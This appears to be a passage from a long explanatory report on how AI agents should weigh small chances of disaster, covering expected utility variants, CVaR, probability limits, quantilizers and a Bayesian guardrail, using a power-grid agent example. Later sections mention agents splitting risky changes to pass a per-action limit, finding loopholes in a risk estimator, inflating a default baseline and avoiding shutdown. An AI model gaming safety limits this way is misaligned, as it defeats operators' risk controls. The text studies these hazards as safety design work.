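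The decision rule better explains why Bankman-Fried thought the risks worth taking, including the risk of prison. Kaplan concluded that he had been "viewing the cost of getting caught, discounted by probability", against the gain from getting away with it. According to Axios' *It haunts me every day* (2024), Kaplan called the world-destroying coin flip a "leitmotif" of his judgment of the case. But stated principles are weak evidence of motive. The prosecutors argued that Bankman-Fried used philosophy to excuse a pursuit of power, and noted that he told a journalist after the collapse that his talk of ethics was mostly a "front". The money also paid for a $30 million penthouse, which is hard to explain as an attempt to maximize the world's welfare. The case is good evidence that he knowingly accepted a risk of disaster, but much weaker evidence that a sincere risk-neutral altruist would have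 done the same.

### Whether the gambler is making a mistake

Economists have argued for decades about whether the arithmetic of repeated bets shows that maximizing expected value is an error. Paul Samuelson insisted that it doesn't. The Kelly bettor will almost certainly end up richer than the one who stakes everything, but that is only one thing an agent might want. If an agent values each extra dollar equally, the tiny chance of an astronomical fortune is worth more to it than the Kelly bettor's prospects, whether the bet is repeated 100 times or a million.

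Samuelson's objection also applies in the other direction, because some agents should bet less than Kelly recommends. Under the welfare function from Growiec and Prettner's work on extinction, where θ measures risk aversion, the best stake on the 51/49 coin is about 2% divided by θ. An agent with θ = 1 values the logarithm of its money and stakes the Kelly amount, 2%. The stake is about 1% if θ = 2 and about 4% if θ = 0.5. None of these stakes depends on how many rounds remain.

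Kelly conceded much of this in 1956, writing that if the game ends after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke compared with having a fortune. The essay *On Kelly and altruism*, on the forum LessWrong, concludes that an agent with a well-defined utility function should maximize that function and ignore Kelly's rule. The rule is for someone who wants to be almost sure of ending up richer than any other stake would have made them.

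The physicist Ole Peters objects to the use of expected value itself. In a 2019 article in *Nature Physics*, he argued that economics wrongly treats an average over many possible worlds as if it described what happens to one person over time. The average over worlds matches the average over time only for processes that physicists call ergodic, and the wealth of a gambler who keeps reinvesting is not ergodic. Peters's standard example is a fair coin that raises a player's wealth by 50% on heads and cuts it by 40% on tails. The expected gain is 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player who keeps going loses about 5% a round over time. On this view, called ergodicity economics, a person doesn't need a special dislike of risk to refuse the game, because repeated play would make them poorer.

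Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang replied in the same journal in 2020. They pointed out that expected utility theory, which weighs how much an agent values each outcome by its probability, does not assume that wealth is ergodic. It also covers one-time choices, which have no long run to average over.

The two sides agree on every number in the table above. Peters's criticism is a useful warning against reading "an expected gain of 5%" as a forecast of what one gambler will receive. It is weaker as a guide to what agents should want. For these bets, it leads to the same stakes as valuing the logarithm of wealth, and it leaves open Samuelson's question of why every agent should value wealth that way. An agent whose goals are linear in the amount at stake has made no error in arithmetic, so showing it the median outcome will not change its choice. To change that choice, its designers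 would have to change its goals or replace expected value with another rule.

### An agent's own ruin and other people's

In a December 2020 Twitter thread quoted in *On Kelly and altruism*, Bankman-Fried considered a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. A person with $100,000 who followed the Kelly criterion would stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried wrote that he would stake about $50,000, because he planned to give the money away and the world's problems were large enough to absorb trillions of dollars. He would not stake all of it, because "if you bet $100k and lose, you can never bet again."

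This reason can lead even a risk-neutral agent to decline a bet. Suppose a gambler with $100,000 also expects to earn $10,000 later, but only if still solvent. Staking everything on the 51/49 coin now adds $2,000 in expected winnings but costs $4,900 in expected future income, so the gambler declines. The same is true for any future income above about $4,100, provided that income does not grow with the winnings. In the original game, a gambler who doubles the money also doubles the value of every later bet, so the prospect of later bets gives a risk-neutral gambler no reason to decline.

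Bankman-Fried's bet shows how weak the reason for holding money back can be. Betting the second $50,000 would have added about $50 million to his expected winnings. A risk-neutral donor should keep that $50,000 only if, after losing the first half, they would expect it to do more than about $55 million of good.

The reason also applies only to the agent's own losses. If the grid agent causes a blackout and its operators keep it running, it loses no future reward, even if the utility goes bankrupt and people die. If they switch it off, it loses only the savings it would still have made, which are tiny compared with the cost of a blackout. Near the end of its assignment, it has almost no savings left to make, so the prospect of being switched off no longer deters it.

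An agent that protects its own trading account may therefore be careless with a power grid. To learn how it treats other people's losses, evaluators have to test it on disasters that leave its own future reward untouched. Making every disaster end the agent's reward is not a good solution, because an agent that is careful only to protect its future reward also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Instead, the agent's goals have to count the blackout itself as a loss.

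## Choosing a decision rule for small chances of disaster

A risk-neutral grid agent that counts the blackout's full $10 billion cost will pay up to $100,000 for the test. An agent with the same forecast but a different decision rule might pay $2 million, or nothing.

### Bending the utility function

In expected utility theory, an agent gives each outcome a number, its utility, and chooses the option with the highest

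expected utility = sum of (probability × utility)

The shape of the utility curve determines the agent's attitude to risk. If the curve is concave, each extra dollar gained adds less than the one before, and each extra dollar lost hurts more. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, train language models to be cautious with their own resources, using a common concave curve called constant absolute risk aversion:

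u(x) = −e^(−αx)

Here x is the amount gained or lost, and a larger α means more caution. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the guaranteed amount that the agent values as much as the gamble. With α at 0.01 per dollar, an even chance of $100 or nothing has a certainty equivalent of about $38.

The right α depends on the size of the stakes. If α is 1 per $10 billion, the grid agent will pay up to $172,000 for the test to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 billion. If α is ten times larger, it will pay up to $199 million. If its designer copies the α of 0.01 per dollar that suits a $100 bet, it will pay up to about $1,150 less than the full $10 billion.

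The agent becomes this cautious because its utility has an upper bound but falls without limit as losses grow. The upper bound limits the risk that any gain can justify, as in Growiec and Prettner's model of extinction.

A floor would prevent the extreme payments, but it would also stop the agent from distinguishing large disasters from larger ones. Suppose the agent counts a loss of x as

$10 billion × (1 − e^(−x / $10 billion))

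The $10 billion blackout then counts as $6.3 billion. A $100 billion disaster and a $1 trillion disaster both count as almost exactly $10 billion, so the agent will accept the same chance of either. The agent also gambles when things are going badly. Faced with a certain $10 billion blackout, it would rather flip a coin between no loss and a $1 trillion disaster, because the coin flip counts as an expected loss of only $5 billion.

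*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) gives a starker example. If a coin lands heads, a huge number of people will live unhappy lives, and if it lands tails, one person gets a lollipop. An agent with a floor on its utility may agree to make the number of unhappy lives far larger in exchange for a second lollipop. Kosonen also points out that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require both a ceiling and a floor, so a designer who leaves out the floor must give up part of the theory's usual justification.

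### Giving the worst outcomes extra weight

Two people might both prefer one guaranteed cup of coffee to an even chance of two cups or none. One can't tolerate a second cup, while the other would enjoy it as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting some coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) uses an example like this to show that expected utility theory has to describe both people with the same concave utility curve.

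With a concave curve, caution about small bets also implies caution about large ones. The economist Matthew Rabin proved that if an expected utility maximizer, whatever its wealth, would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, it must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount.

In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak separates the two reasons for caution. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, keeps the utility curve and adds a risk function, r. If an option has a bad outcome with probability p and a good one otherwise, then

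value = u(bad) + r(1 − p) × (u(good) − u(bad))

The agent starts from the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(q), where q is the probability of getting that improvement. With more outcomes, it adds each further improvement in the same way. If r(q) = q, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(q) = q², the grid agent treats the blackout as about twice as likely as it is and pays up to $200,000 for the test.

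With r(q) = q^10, the agent treats the blackout as ten times as likely as it is, which would offset the mistaken $1 billion harm weight. But it would also value an even chance of $1,000 or nothing at about $1. A designer who wants caution only about rare disasters needs a function that bends sharply just below certainty and is nearly straight elsewhere.

Buchak's theory can also explain a well-known pattern of choices. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Now add an 89% chance of $1 million to both options. The 11% chance becomes a sure $1 million, and most people switch to it. Expected utility theory can't explain the switch with any utility curve, because adding the same thing to both options doesn't change which has the higher expected utility. Buchak's theory can, by using a risk function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. But an agent with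 such a risk function may abandon its plans partway through. It may also turn down free information, which is a serious fault in an agent that decides whether to run tests.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is an extreme version of the same idea. It is the average loss across the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%, and ignores everything else:

CVaR = 1/(1 − c) × ∫ q(s) ds, for s from c to 1

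Here q(s) is the loss that the agent stays at or below with probability s, and c is 0.95 for the worst 5%. The blackout accounts for 1/5,000 of the probability in the grid agent's worst 5% of outcomes, so the average loss across those outcomes is $2 million, and the agent will pay that much for the test. However, once the chance of a blackout reaches 5%, the worst 5% consists entirely of blackouts, so the agent treats a 5% chance and a 50% chance as equally bad.

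CVaR is also hard to measure, because even 10,000 simulated runs without the test would probably contain no blackout, so skipping the test would look like a pure saving. In *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) fit a statistical curve to all losses above a high threshold and extend it to losses too rare to appear in the sample. In a simulated financial hedging task, agents trained this way lost less in extreme markets than agents trained on the measured CVaR. The method depends on moderate losses carrying information about extreme ones, but a record of routine outages may reveal little about a regional blackout.

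Training with CVaR is also harder. Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* that CVaR lacks the simple step-by-step form reinforcement learning usually relies on, because it depends on the run as a whole. They restore such a form by having the agent track an extra variable.

A better CVaR doesn't always mean fewer disasters. *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026) compares agents that defend a simulated computer network. Among three designs trained without constraints, the one with the best CVaR (the average score in its worst 10% of episodes) had a catastrophe in 3.5% of episodes, against 1.5% and 1.0% for the other two. The paper defined a catastrophe by the level of security alerts but calculated CVaR from the overall score. A designer therefore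 has to make sure that the score being averaged fully reflects the severity of the disaster.

### Putting disaster avoidance first

Under absolute priority, the grid agent considers cost only when two options are equally safe, so it runs the test at any price.

The rule breaks an axiom called continuity. Under that axiom, an agent that prefers $20,000 to nothing, and nothing to a blackout, should accept a small enough chance of a blackout in exchange for the $20,000. An agent following the rule would refuse any chance, however small. The rule also needs a sharp definition of disaster, because a blackout just below the cutoff gets no priority. A milder version ignores differences in the chance of disaster below a stated probability, which amounts to a cap on risk.

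### The devil's 50,000 trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every rule for weighing chances against payoffs has at least one of three unattractive features. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the payoff by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%.

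| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.005% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Each swap looks like a bargain, but someone who accepts all of them will almost certainly die that night.

A reckless theory ranks each ticket in the series above the one before, and the last above the first. For any sure gain, and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble better. A timid theory rejects some step in the series, where no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. The remaining option is to rank each ticket above the one before without ranking the last above the first. Such preferences are intransitive and can be circular. Gustafsson (2022) describes how a trader could exploit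 an agent with circular preferences by leading it through a series of swaps and charging it to return to where it started.

For disasters, the chain starts with a certain loss of $1 million, and each step makes the loss ten times larger and 0.1% less likely. If every step makes matters worse, a sure loss of $1 million is better than a 1-in-10^21 chance of a sufficiently enormous disaster. Beckstead and Thomas call this "negative recklessness", although in everyday terms it is extreme caution. A negatively timid agent, such as one whose utility has a floor, would accept any increase in the damage from some sufficiently large disaster to make it 0.1% less likely.

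An agent can treat gains and losses differently. Constant absolute risk aversion is timid about gains because its utility function has a ceiling, but it always counts a larger disaster as worse. CVaR is also timid about gains and counts larger disasters as worse. Risk-weighted expected utility remains reckless about gains unless utility has a ceiling, because a large enough prize outweighs any reduction in the weight given to its probability.

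Timidity about gains has problems of its own. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a coin that gives 10^10 years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Someone close to the ceiling would refuse to raise the prize to 10^80 years if this added one second of misery on tails. A ceiling can also make a choice depend on things the agent can't affect. If life in ancient Egypt was very good, the world's total value may already be close to the ceiling, leaving little to gain from helping people today. Constant absolute risk aversion avoids this dependence, because adding a fixed amount to every outcome multiplies all the utilities by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same.

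### Ignoring very small probabilities

In 1714, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli responded to the St Petersburg game by proposing another way to be timid, which is to treat very small probabilities as zero. *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (Monton 2019) defends this idea, partly because of a case called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises a thousand quadrillion happy days in return for a little money. The promise is almost certainly false, but a large enough number of days makes paying worthwhile in expectation, unless the agent rounds the probability down to zero.

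The same rounding also makes an agent ignore improbable disasters. What the agent does in the grid example depends on the threshold, and Kosonen records very different proposals. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. His contemporary Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, and Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion. With Buffon's threshold, the grid agent ignores its 1-in-100,000 chance of a blackout and skips the test to save a single cent, whereas with Condorcet's it counts the blackout in full and runs the test.

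Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that, below the risk threshold, an agent using this kind of rule is indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a small risk of a bad outcome and the same risk of a far worse one.

A designer also has to decide what counts as one outcome. Pruss (2022) describes a game that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some huge number. The game is clearly worth playing, but the rule discards every possible payout because each is so improbable. A grid agent could ignore the risk of a blackout in the same way if it treated each combination of failing substation and minute as a separate outcome, and it would ignore more of the risk as its forecast became more detailed.

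Beckstead and Thomas describe, but don't endorse, a fix called tail discounting. The agent ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small share at each end, except to break ties. This solves the problem of detailed forecasts, but it is almost the reverse of CVaR because it discards the worst outcomes first.

Any fixed threshold also makes the agent's choice depend on when someone asks. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold refuses to skip a test when the chance of a blackout is 1 in 5,000. The day before, its operators ask it to commit to skipping the test if a certain fault appears, which has a 1-in-20 chance of happening. That makes the overall chance of a blackout 1 in 100,000, so the agent agrees. If the fault appears, the chance rises to 1 in 5,000, and the agent will pay its operators to release it from the commitment. Kosonen considers this kind of exploitation perhaps the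 most serious problem for discounting. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of the rule leads either to the long-shot bets it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences.

An agent that ignored only improbable good outcomes would refuse the mugger and still count the risk of a blackout, but it would also give up on improbable rescues. If a blackout is otherwise certain, a $100 measure with a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing it is worth $100,000 in expectation, yet the agent wouldn't spend the $100. Kosonen describes a similar failure involving many agents. An asteroid is heading for Earth, and each of many defense systems has a tiny chance of stopping it. Together they would probably succeed, but the operators all ignore their own system's tiny chance, so none of them fires.

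### Whether to accept long shots

Monton's main argument is that people live only once. Maximizing expected value works well over a long series of similar bets, but nobody lives long enough to expect to win a 1-in-a-quadrillion bet. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism*, which uses "fanaticism" for roughly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness, replies that this argument may suit choices about one's own life but is weaker for moral choices, because so many people make them that even improbable bets succeed for someone. The reply is even stronger for rare disasters, since one AI system may make the same kind of decision on many power grids.

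Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* defends ignoring tiny probabilities for a different reason, that the evidence is often too coarse to determine them. This is a fair objection to paying the mugger. For a disaster, though, coarse evidence also means the true probability could be much higher than the estimate, and underestimating it by rounding down to zero is more dangerous than overestimating it.

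The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that decision-makers with limited time can't be perfectly precise, so they must be free to treat some tiny probability, ε, as zero. Wilkinson replies that the same tolerance would then apply to the new limit. If ε counts as zero, so should 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually every probability.

Wilkinson doubts that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are reliable, though they seem to favor ignoring them. In one experiment, many people rated an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm as no worse than an operation with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. Ignoring a 1-in-a-billion chance may seem reasonable largely because of the same habit of treating small risks as if they were zero.

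Wilkinson also gives an argument for recklessness. Multiplying every payoff in a choice by the same number should not change which option is better. Someone who accepts this but rejects recklessness must accept the seemingly absurd conclusion that there are two probabilities, as close together as you like, such that the smallest benefit at the higher one is at least as good as the greatest benefit at the lower one.

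But recklessness also has absurd consequences. Kosonen imagines an agent with a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game. The ticket will win a finite prize, which the agent will then pay $100 to swap for a new ticket to the ordinary game, because a reckless agent values that ticket above any finite prize. Knowing this in advance, the agent pays $50 to prevent the swap, and so pays to keep a ticket it already owned. Beckstead and Thomas add that, under weak assumptions, a reckless agent prefers any chance of an infinite reward to any finite reward. Kosonen concludes that every approach must give up some appealing principle of rationality.

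A designer can avoid part of this dispute. Wilkinson accepts that the multiplication argument doesn't apply to money, because the first dollar can reasonably matter more than the hundredth dollar. A ceiling on the value of dollars saved is therefore much easier to defend than a ceiling on the value of lives saved. The argument has more force against a floor on harm, which would make each further death count for less. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) states the reckless view for disasters as well as prizes. A designer can favor caution about disasters without accepting long-shot bets for gain.

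### What a designer has to specify

Each rule replaces one difficult choice with another. The table shows the highest chance of a blackout that the grid agent would accept under each rule to save $20,000, assuming the example settings above and a $10 billion loss from the blackout.

| Rule | Highest chance accepted | What the designer has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 2 in a million | The harm weight |
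| Constant absolute risk aversion, α of 1 per $10 billion | 1.2 in a million | An α suited to the largest likely loss |
| Utility with a floor at $10 billion | 3.2 in a million | A floor far beyond the worst possible disaster |
| Risk-weighted expected utility, r(q) = q² | 1 in a million | How steep r is near certainty |
| CVaR of the worst 5% | 0.1 in a million | The size of the tail, and a way to estimate it |
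| Ignoring chances below 1 in 10,000 | Just under 100 in a million | The threshold, and what counts as one outcome |
| Absolute priority for avoiding disaster | None | Exactly which outcomes are disasters |

Only absolute priority removes the need for a harm weight. The mistaken $1 billion figure makes the limits for expected value, risk-weighted expected utility and CVaR ten times looser. Under a risk-averse rule, that mistake can go unnoticed in one test and show up in another, so a designer should correct the harm weight before adding caution.

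The safest utility curve for the grid agent has a ceiling on gains and no floor on losses. But the agent's choices then depend on its estimates for the largest and rarest disasters, which are the hardest to check. If it overestimates the chance of a vast disaster by a factor of a thousand, it may spend a fortune on a trivial danger. No utility curve will reliably protect the grid if the agent underestimates that chance by as much.

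## Setting a limit on the chance of disaster

A designer can forbid any action whose estimated chance of causing a disaster exceeds a fixed limit. The agent then picks the remaining action with the highest expected gain. With a limit of 1 in a million, the grid agent would run the test even if skipping it saved $1 billion, because skipping it carries ten times the permitted risk. The rule doesn't use the harm weight, so a mistake in that weight can't loosen it.

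### The first atomic test

The best-known limit of this kind is a chance of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would destroy the world, though it is doubtful that anyone used this limit.

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group in Berkeley whether an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The heat from fusion might fuse more nitrogen, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was worried enough to take a train to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, studied the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview that Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

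Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the detailed argument in a secret report in 1946, the year after the test. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the reaction can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air radiates energy away. The three men therefore calculated both rates over a range of temperatures. Where they lacked data, they made assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as that every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic reaction they thought likely. Even so, the calculated losses were always at least 1.6 times the gains. The margin was that narrow only at temperatures that no bomb then planned could have produced in a large enough volume of air.

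Before the test, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Wiescher and Langanke conclude that physicists could not yet rule out ignition. Measurements at Oak Ridge in the 1950s showed that fusion was less likely than the report had assumed. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a later computer simulation of a 375-megaton explosion at the Livermore weapons laboratory. Even with deliberately exaggerated fusion rates, the reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

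The three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would let the project proceed only if the calculated chance of disaster was below that figure. Horgan gives Buck's number as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Bethe denied that any such limit existed: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus also questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Compton's quotes repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word.

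Bethe was defending his colleagues, and he had earlier called public concern about ignition "very well taken" (Bethe 1946). Bethe also said that Compton never saw his calculations, so Compton may privately have thought in terms of odds. But the surviving calculation compares two rates of energy flow rather than producing a probability, so it could not have shown that the risk was below three in a million. If Compton had applied that limit, he would have been willing to accept about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people then alive.

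### Training against a catastrophe that must never happen

The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed in *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) that designers judge an agent separately on its chance of ever causing a catastrophe and on the reward it earns if it doesn't. That way, no amount of reward can compensate for a catastrophe.

During training, a judge reviews records of what the agent observed and did, and marks some as catastrophic. The records can come from invented situations, so training can start before the agent operates a real power grid. Ideally, training would run the agent in every possible environment, add each catastrophic record to its training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. Christiano shows that this works for a competent learner, but the search would take impossibly long. Instead, a second AI, the adversary, controls the environment and earns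 a reward for provoking a catastrophe. The agent starts its next real task only after the adversary has failed to provoke one in a set number of games.

An adversary that plays the grid's environment can always pick the one software fault in 100,000 that causes a blackout. The agent then learns to run the test because a blackout is possible, however improbable. The judge limits this caution, because it should mark a record as catastrophic only if the situation was plausible and the agent made a terrible decision. If the judge considers a 1-in-100,000 fault too far-fetched, the agent learns nothing from it. Christiano's method therefore still has a probability limit, set by the judge's sense of what is plausible.

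Christiano also assumes that some policy never leads to catastrophe, whatever the environment does. A commenter on the post objects that no such policy exists if the judge looks only at outcomes, because an earthquake can black out the grid regardless of the agent's actions. The judge has to assess whether it was knowable that the agent's actions would cause harm.

### When waiting is also dangerous

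Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, studied a harder case, in which a disaster may strike at any step until someone averts it. The agent can take the next step itself or hand it to a human advisor. The advisor rarely makes a fatal mistake and sometimes takes the right step, but may be far too slow to avert the disaster alone.

Let δ be the chance of disaster per step and τ the expected number of steps that the best policy needs to avert it. The agent discounts the future by a factor of 1 − α per step. If disasters are frequent compared with 1/α steps and averting one is quick by the same standard, Kosoy's theorem gives

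shortfall from the best policy ≤ constant × δ × τ^(1/4) × α^(−3/4)

In Kosoy's example, only one string of n zeros and ones averts the disaster, and confirming a wrong string causes it. The advisor can recognize the right string but types at random, and would need about 2^n steps to produce it. The chance of disaster is 1/n^5 per step, so the advisor almost certainly fails when n is large. The agent has a short list of candidate strings, so it can type one in and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it. With τ = n and α = 1/n^6, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), and so does the agent's chance of disaster.

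The theorem shows that an agent can safely use an advisor who could not have solved the problem alone. But it doesn't come close to guaranteeing a limit such as 1 in a million, because making the bound ten times smaller requires an n 10,000 times larger, and the constant is unknown.

### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer limits risk without estimating it. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. If the agent takes the highest-scoring action, it may choose one that no human trader would try. A quantilizer starts from a baseline, such as the range of things human traders do, ranks those actions by score, and picks at random from the top fraction q.

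If q is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline. Adding up over all the harmful actions gives Taylor's bound:

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the baseline

The bound also covers the probability of a disaster, by counting a disaster as 1 and anything else as 0. Suppose human operators skip the grid test in 1 of every 1,000 decisions, and the agent's score counts only the money saved, so that skipping always ranks highest. Ignoring other causes of blackouts, the results are:

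| Who decides | How often they skip the test | Chance of a blackout per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Human operators | 0.1% | 1 in 100 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 10% | 1% | 1 in 10 million |
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 10% | 1 in a million |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1% | Always | 1 in 100,000 |
| Agent that maximizes the score | Always | 1 in 100,000 |

This agent gives the blackout no weight, yet with q at 1% it stays within the limit of 1 in a million. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other strategy offers a better guarantee against hidden harm for the same score. Adding a penalty for unusual actions doesn't provide this guarantee, because the agent still picks a single best action, which may be the harmful one.

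The guarantee depends on how safe the baseline is. If the operators have never faced a situation like the current one, their past behavior is weak evidence of what is safe. A quantilizer can also lose benefits of human behavior that its score leaves out. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if such unscored effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad, only exact imitation (q = 100%) has a guarantee.

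### Rejecting an action on a minority forecast

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail, a separate check that can veto an agent's actions. The guardrail keeps many theories of how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. It rejects an action if, under any sufficiently plausible theory, the chance of harm is above a limit.

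Suppose a theory with 98% probability puts the chance that an action causes a blackout at 1 in 10 million, and a theory with 2% probability puts it at 1 in 100,000. The weighted average is about 0.3 in a million. If the limit is 1 in a million, a guardrail that used the average would allow the action, but the cautious guardrail rejects it because the second theory's estimate is above the limit.

A setting called α determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one that has at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and those above it. Bengio and colleagues prove that if

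α < δ × (the true theory's starting probability)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always among those kept. The true chance of harm is then never higher than the guardrail's estimate.

Very small limits make the guardrail much more restrictive. If δ is 1%, the guarantee itself has up to a 1% chance of failing, which is far larger than a limit of 1 in a million. If the true theory has a starting probability of 1 in 1,000, reducing δ to 1 in a million requires an α below 1 in a billion. The guardrail would then keep extremely improbable theories, including some that would rule out almost any action.

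Bengio and colleagues found the same trade-off in a small simulation. An agent chose among ten options for up to 25 steps and died if a reward was too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the average forecast. The experiment shows how the method behaves, but gives little reason to prefer it to using the average forecast.

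### Choosing a limit above zero

Like an infinite penalty, a limit of zero is useless when no option is entirely safe. Even a limit above zero can leave the agent with no permitted action. In the guardrail experiment, the run ended when this happened, but a power grid has to keep running. If a damaged line already creates a 1-in-100 chance of a blackout, and the only repair carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of one, a limit of 1 in a million forbids both repairing the line and leaving it alone.

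A designer can fix this by limiting how much an action adds to the chance of disaster, compared with a specified default such as leaving the line alone. Repairing the line then falls well within the limit. The agent must not be able to influence the default, or it could make the default more dangerous so that the limit would allow riskier actions.

### Splitting one large risk into many small ones

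Suppose a software change carries a 1-in-100,000 chance of a blackout, and the agent divides it into 20 parts, each with a 1-in-2-million chance. Every part passes a limit of 1 in a million, but the total risk is unchanged. An agent that learns by trial and error which plans get approved will learn to divide them, even if it isn't trying to evade the rule. Even without splitting, a limit on each action does little to restrict the total risk of a long task. Bengio and colleagues note that a 10% chance of death at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of dying.

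The reply is to limit the risk of the whole task. The chance of at least one disaster is at most the sum of the chances at each step, so the agent can start with a risk budget of 1 in a million and subtract each step's risk. The 20-part change would exhaust this budget after two parts. *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds a similar limit into training by capping the probability that a run's total penalty exceeds a set amount. An agent could still spread the risk over several tasks or copies of itself, so the limit also needs to cover all tasks and copies together.

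Quantilizers have a worse version of this problem. If a disaster requires three unusual actions in a row, and the agent quantilizes each one separately with q at 1%, the sequence can become a million times (100 × 100 × 100) more likely than under the baseline. Quantilizing whole plans limits the increase to a factor of at most 100, but requires a trusted baseline for whole plans.

### When the forecast is less reliable than the limit

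A forecast that puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million can be wrong if the reasoning behind it is wrong. Suppose one such forecast in 1,000 contains a serious mistake, and the true chance of disaster in those cases is 1%. The mistakes alone contribute 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, to the average chance of disaster, which is ten times the limit of 1 in a million. Even careful work can contain large mistakes. American weapons designers expected 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test in 1954 and got 15, according to a caption in a 2025 reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb.

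A limit also tends to let through the actions whose risk has been underestimated. Suppose 1,000 shortcuts each carry a 1-in-100,000 risk, and the forecasts are accurate for 990 of them but ten times too low for the other ten. A limit of 1 in a million blocks the 990 and lets the agent choose among the ten. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem the related danger that the agent proposing actions might learn to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

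One partial answer, suggested by the atmospheric calculation, is to look for a physical reason why the disaster can't happen and leave a wide margin for error. Engineers could install the new grid software at one substation, which independent breakers would cut off if it failed. The breakers might fail too, but engineers can inspect and test them much more easily than they can verify a forecast of 1 in 10 million. Without such a barrier, a limit that small offers much less protection than it appears to.

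### Accounting for the size of the gain

An agent with a limit on the chance of disaster gives no weight to risks below that limit, just like an agent that ignores very small probabilities. With a limit of 1 in a million, it would accept a 0.9-in-a-million chance of a blackout to save one cent. But it would refuse a 2-in-a-million chance of a blackout to save $1 billion, although the expected loss is only $20,000.

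The first problem goes away if the agent also has a harm weight. It rejects any action above the limit and compares expected gains and losses for the rest, so it no longer risks a blackout for a cent. The limit also protects against a harm weight that is too small. A grid agent with the mistaken $1 billion figure, for example, would still have to run the test.

The second problem remains, because a firm limit sometimes rules out a risk worth taking. The agent can refer those cases to its operators. Chances to save $1 billion should be rare enough for people to examine each one, and an agent that believes it has found one may well have overestimated the gain or underestimated the risk.

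## Checking what training does to the penalty for rare disasters

A designer can set the penalty for a blackout at $10 billion and still get an agent that acts as if blackouts barely matter. Reinforcement learning trains the agent on the rewards for what it did, not on the reward function itself. The harm weight it learns therefore depends on how often disasters happen in training and on what the training algorithm does to the penalty when they happen.

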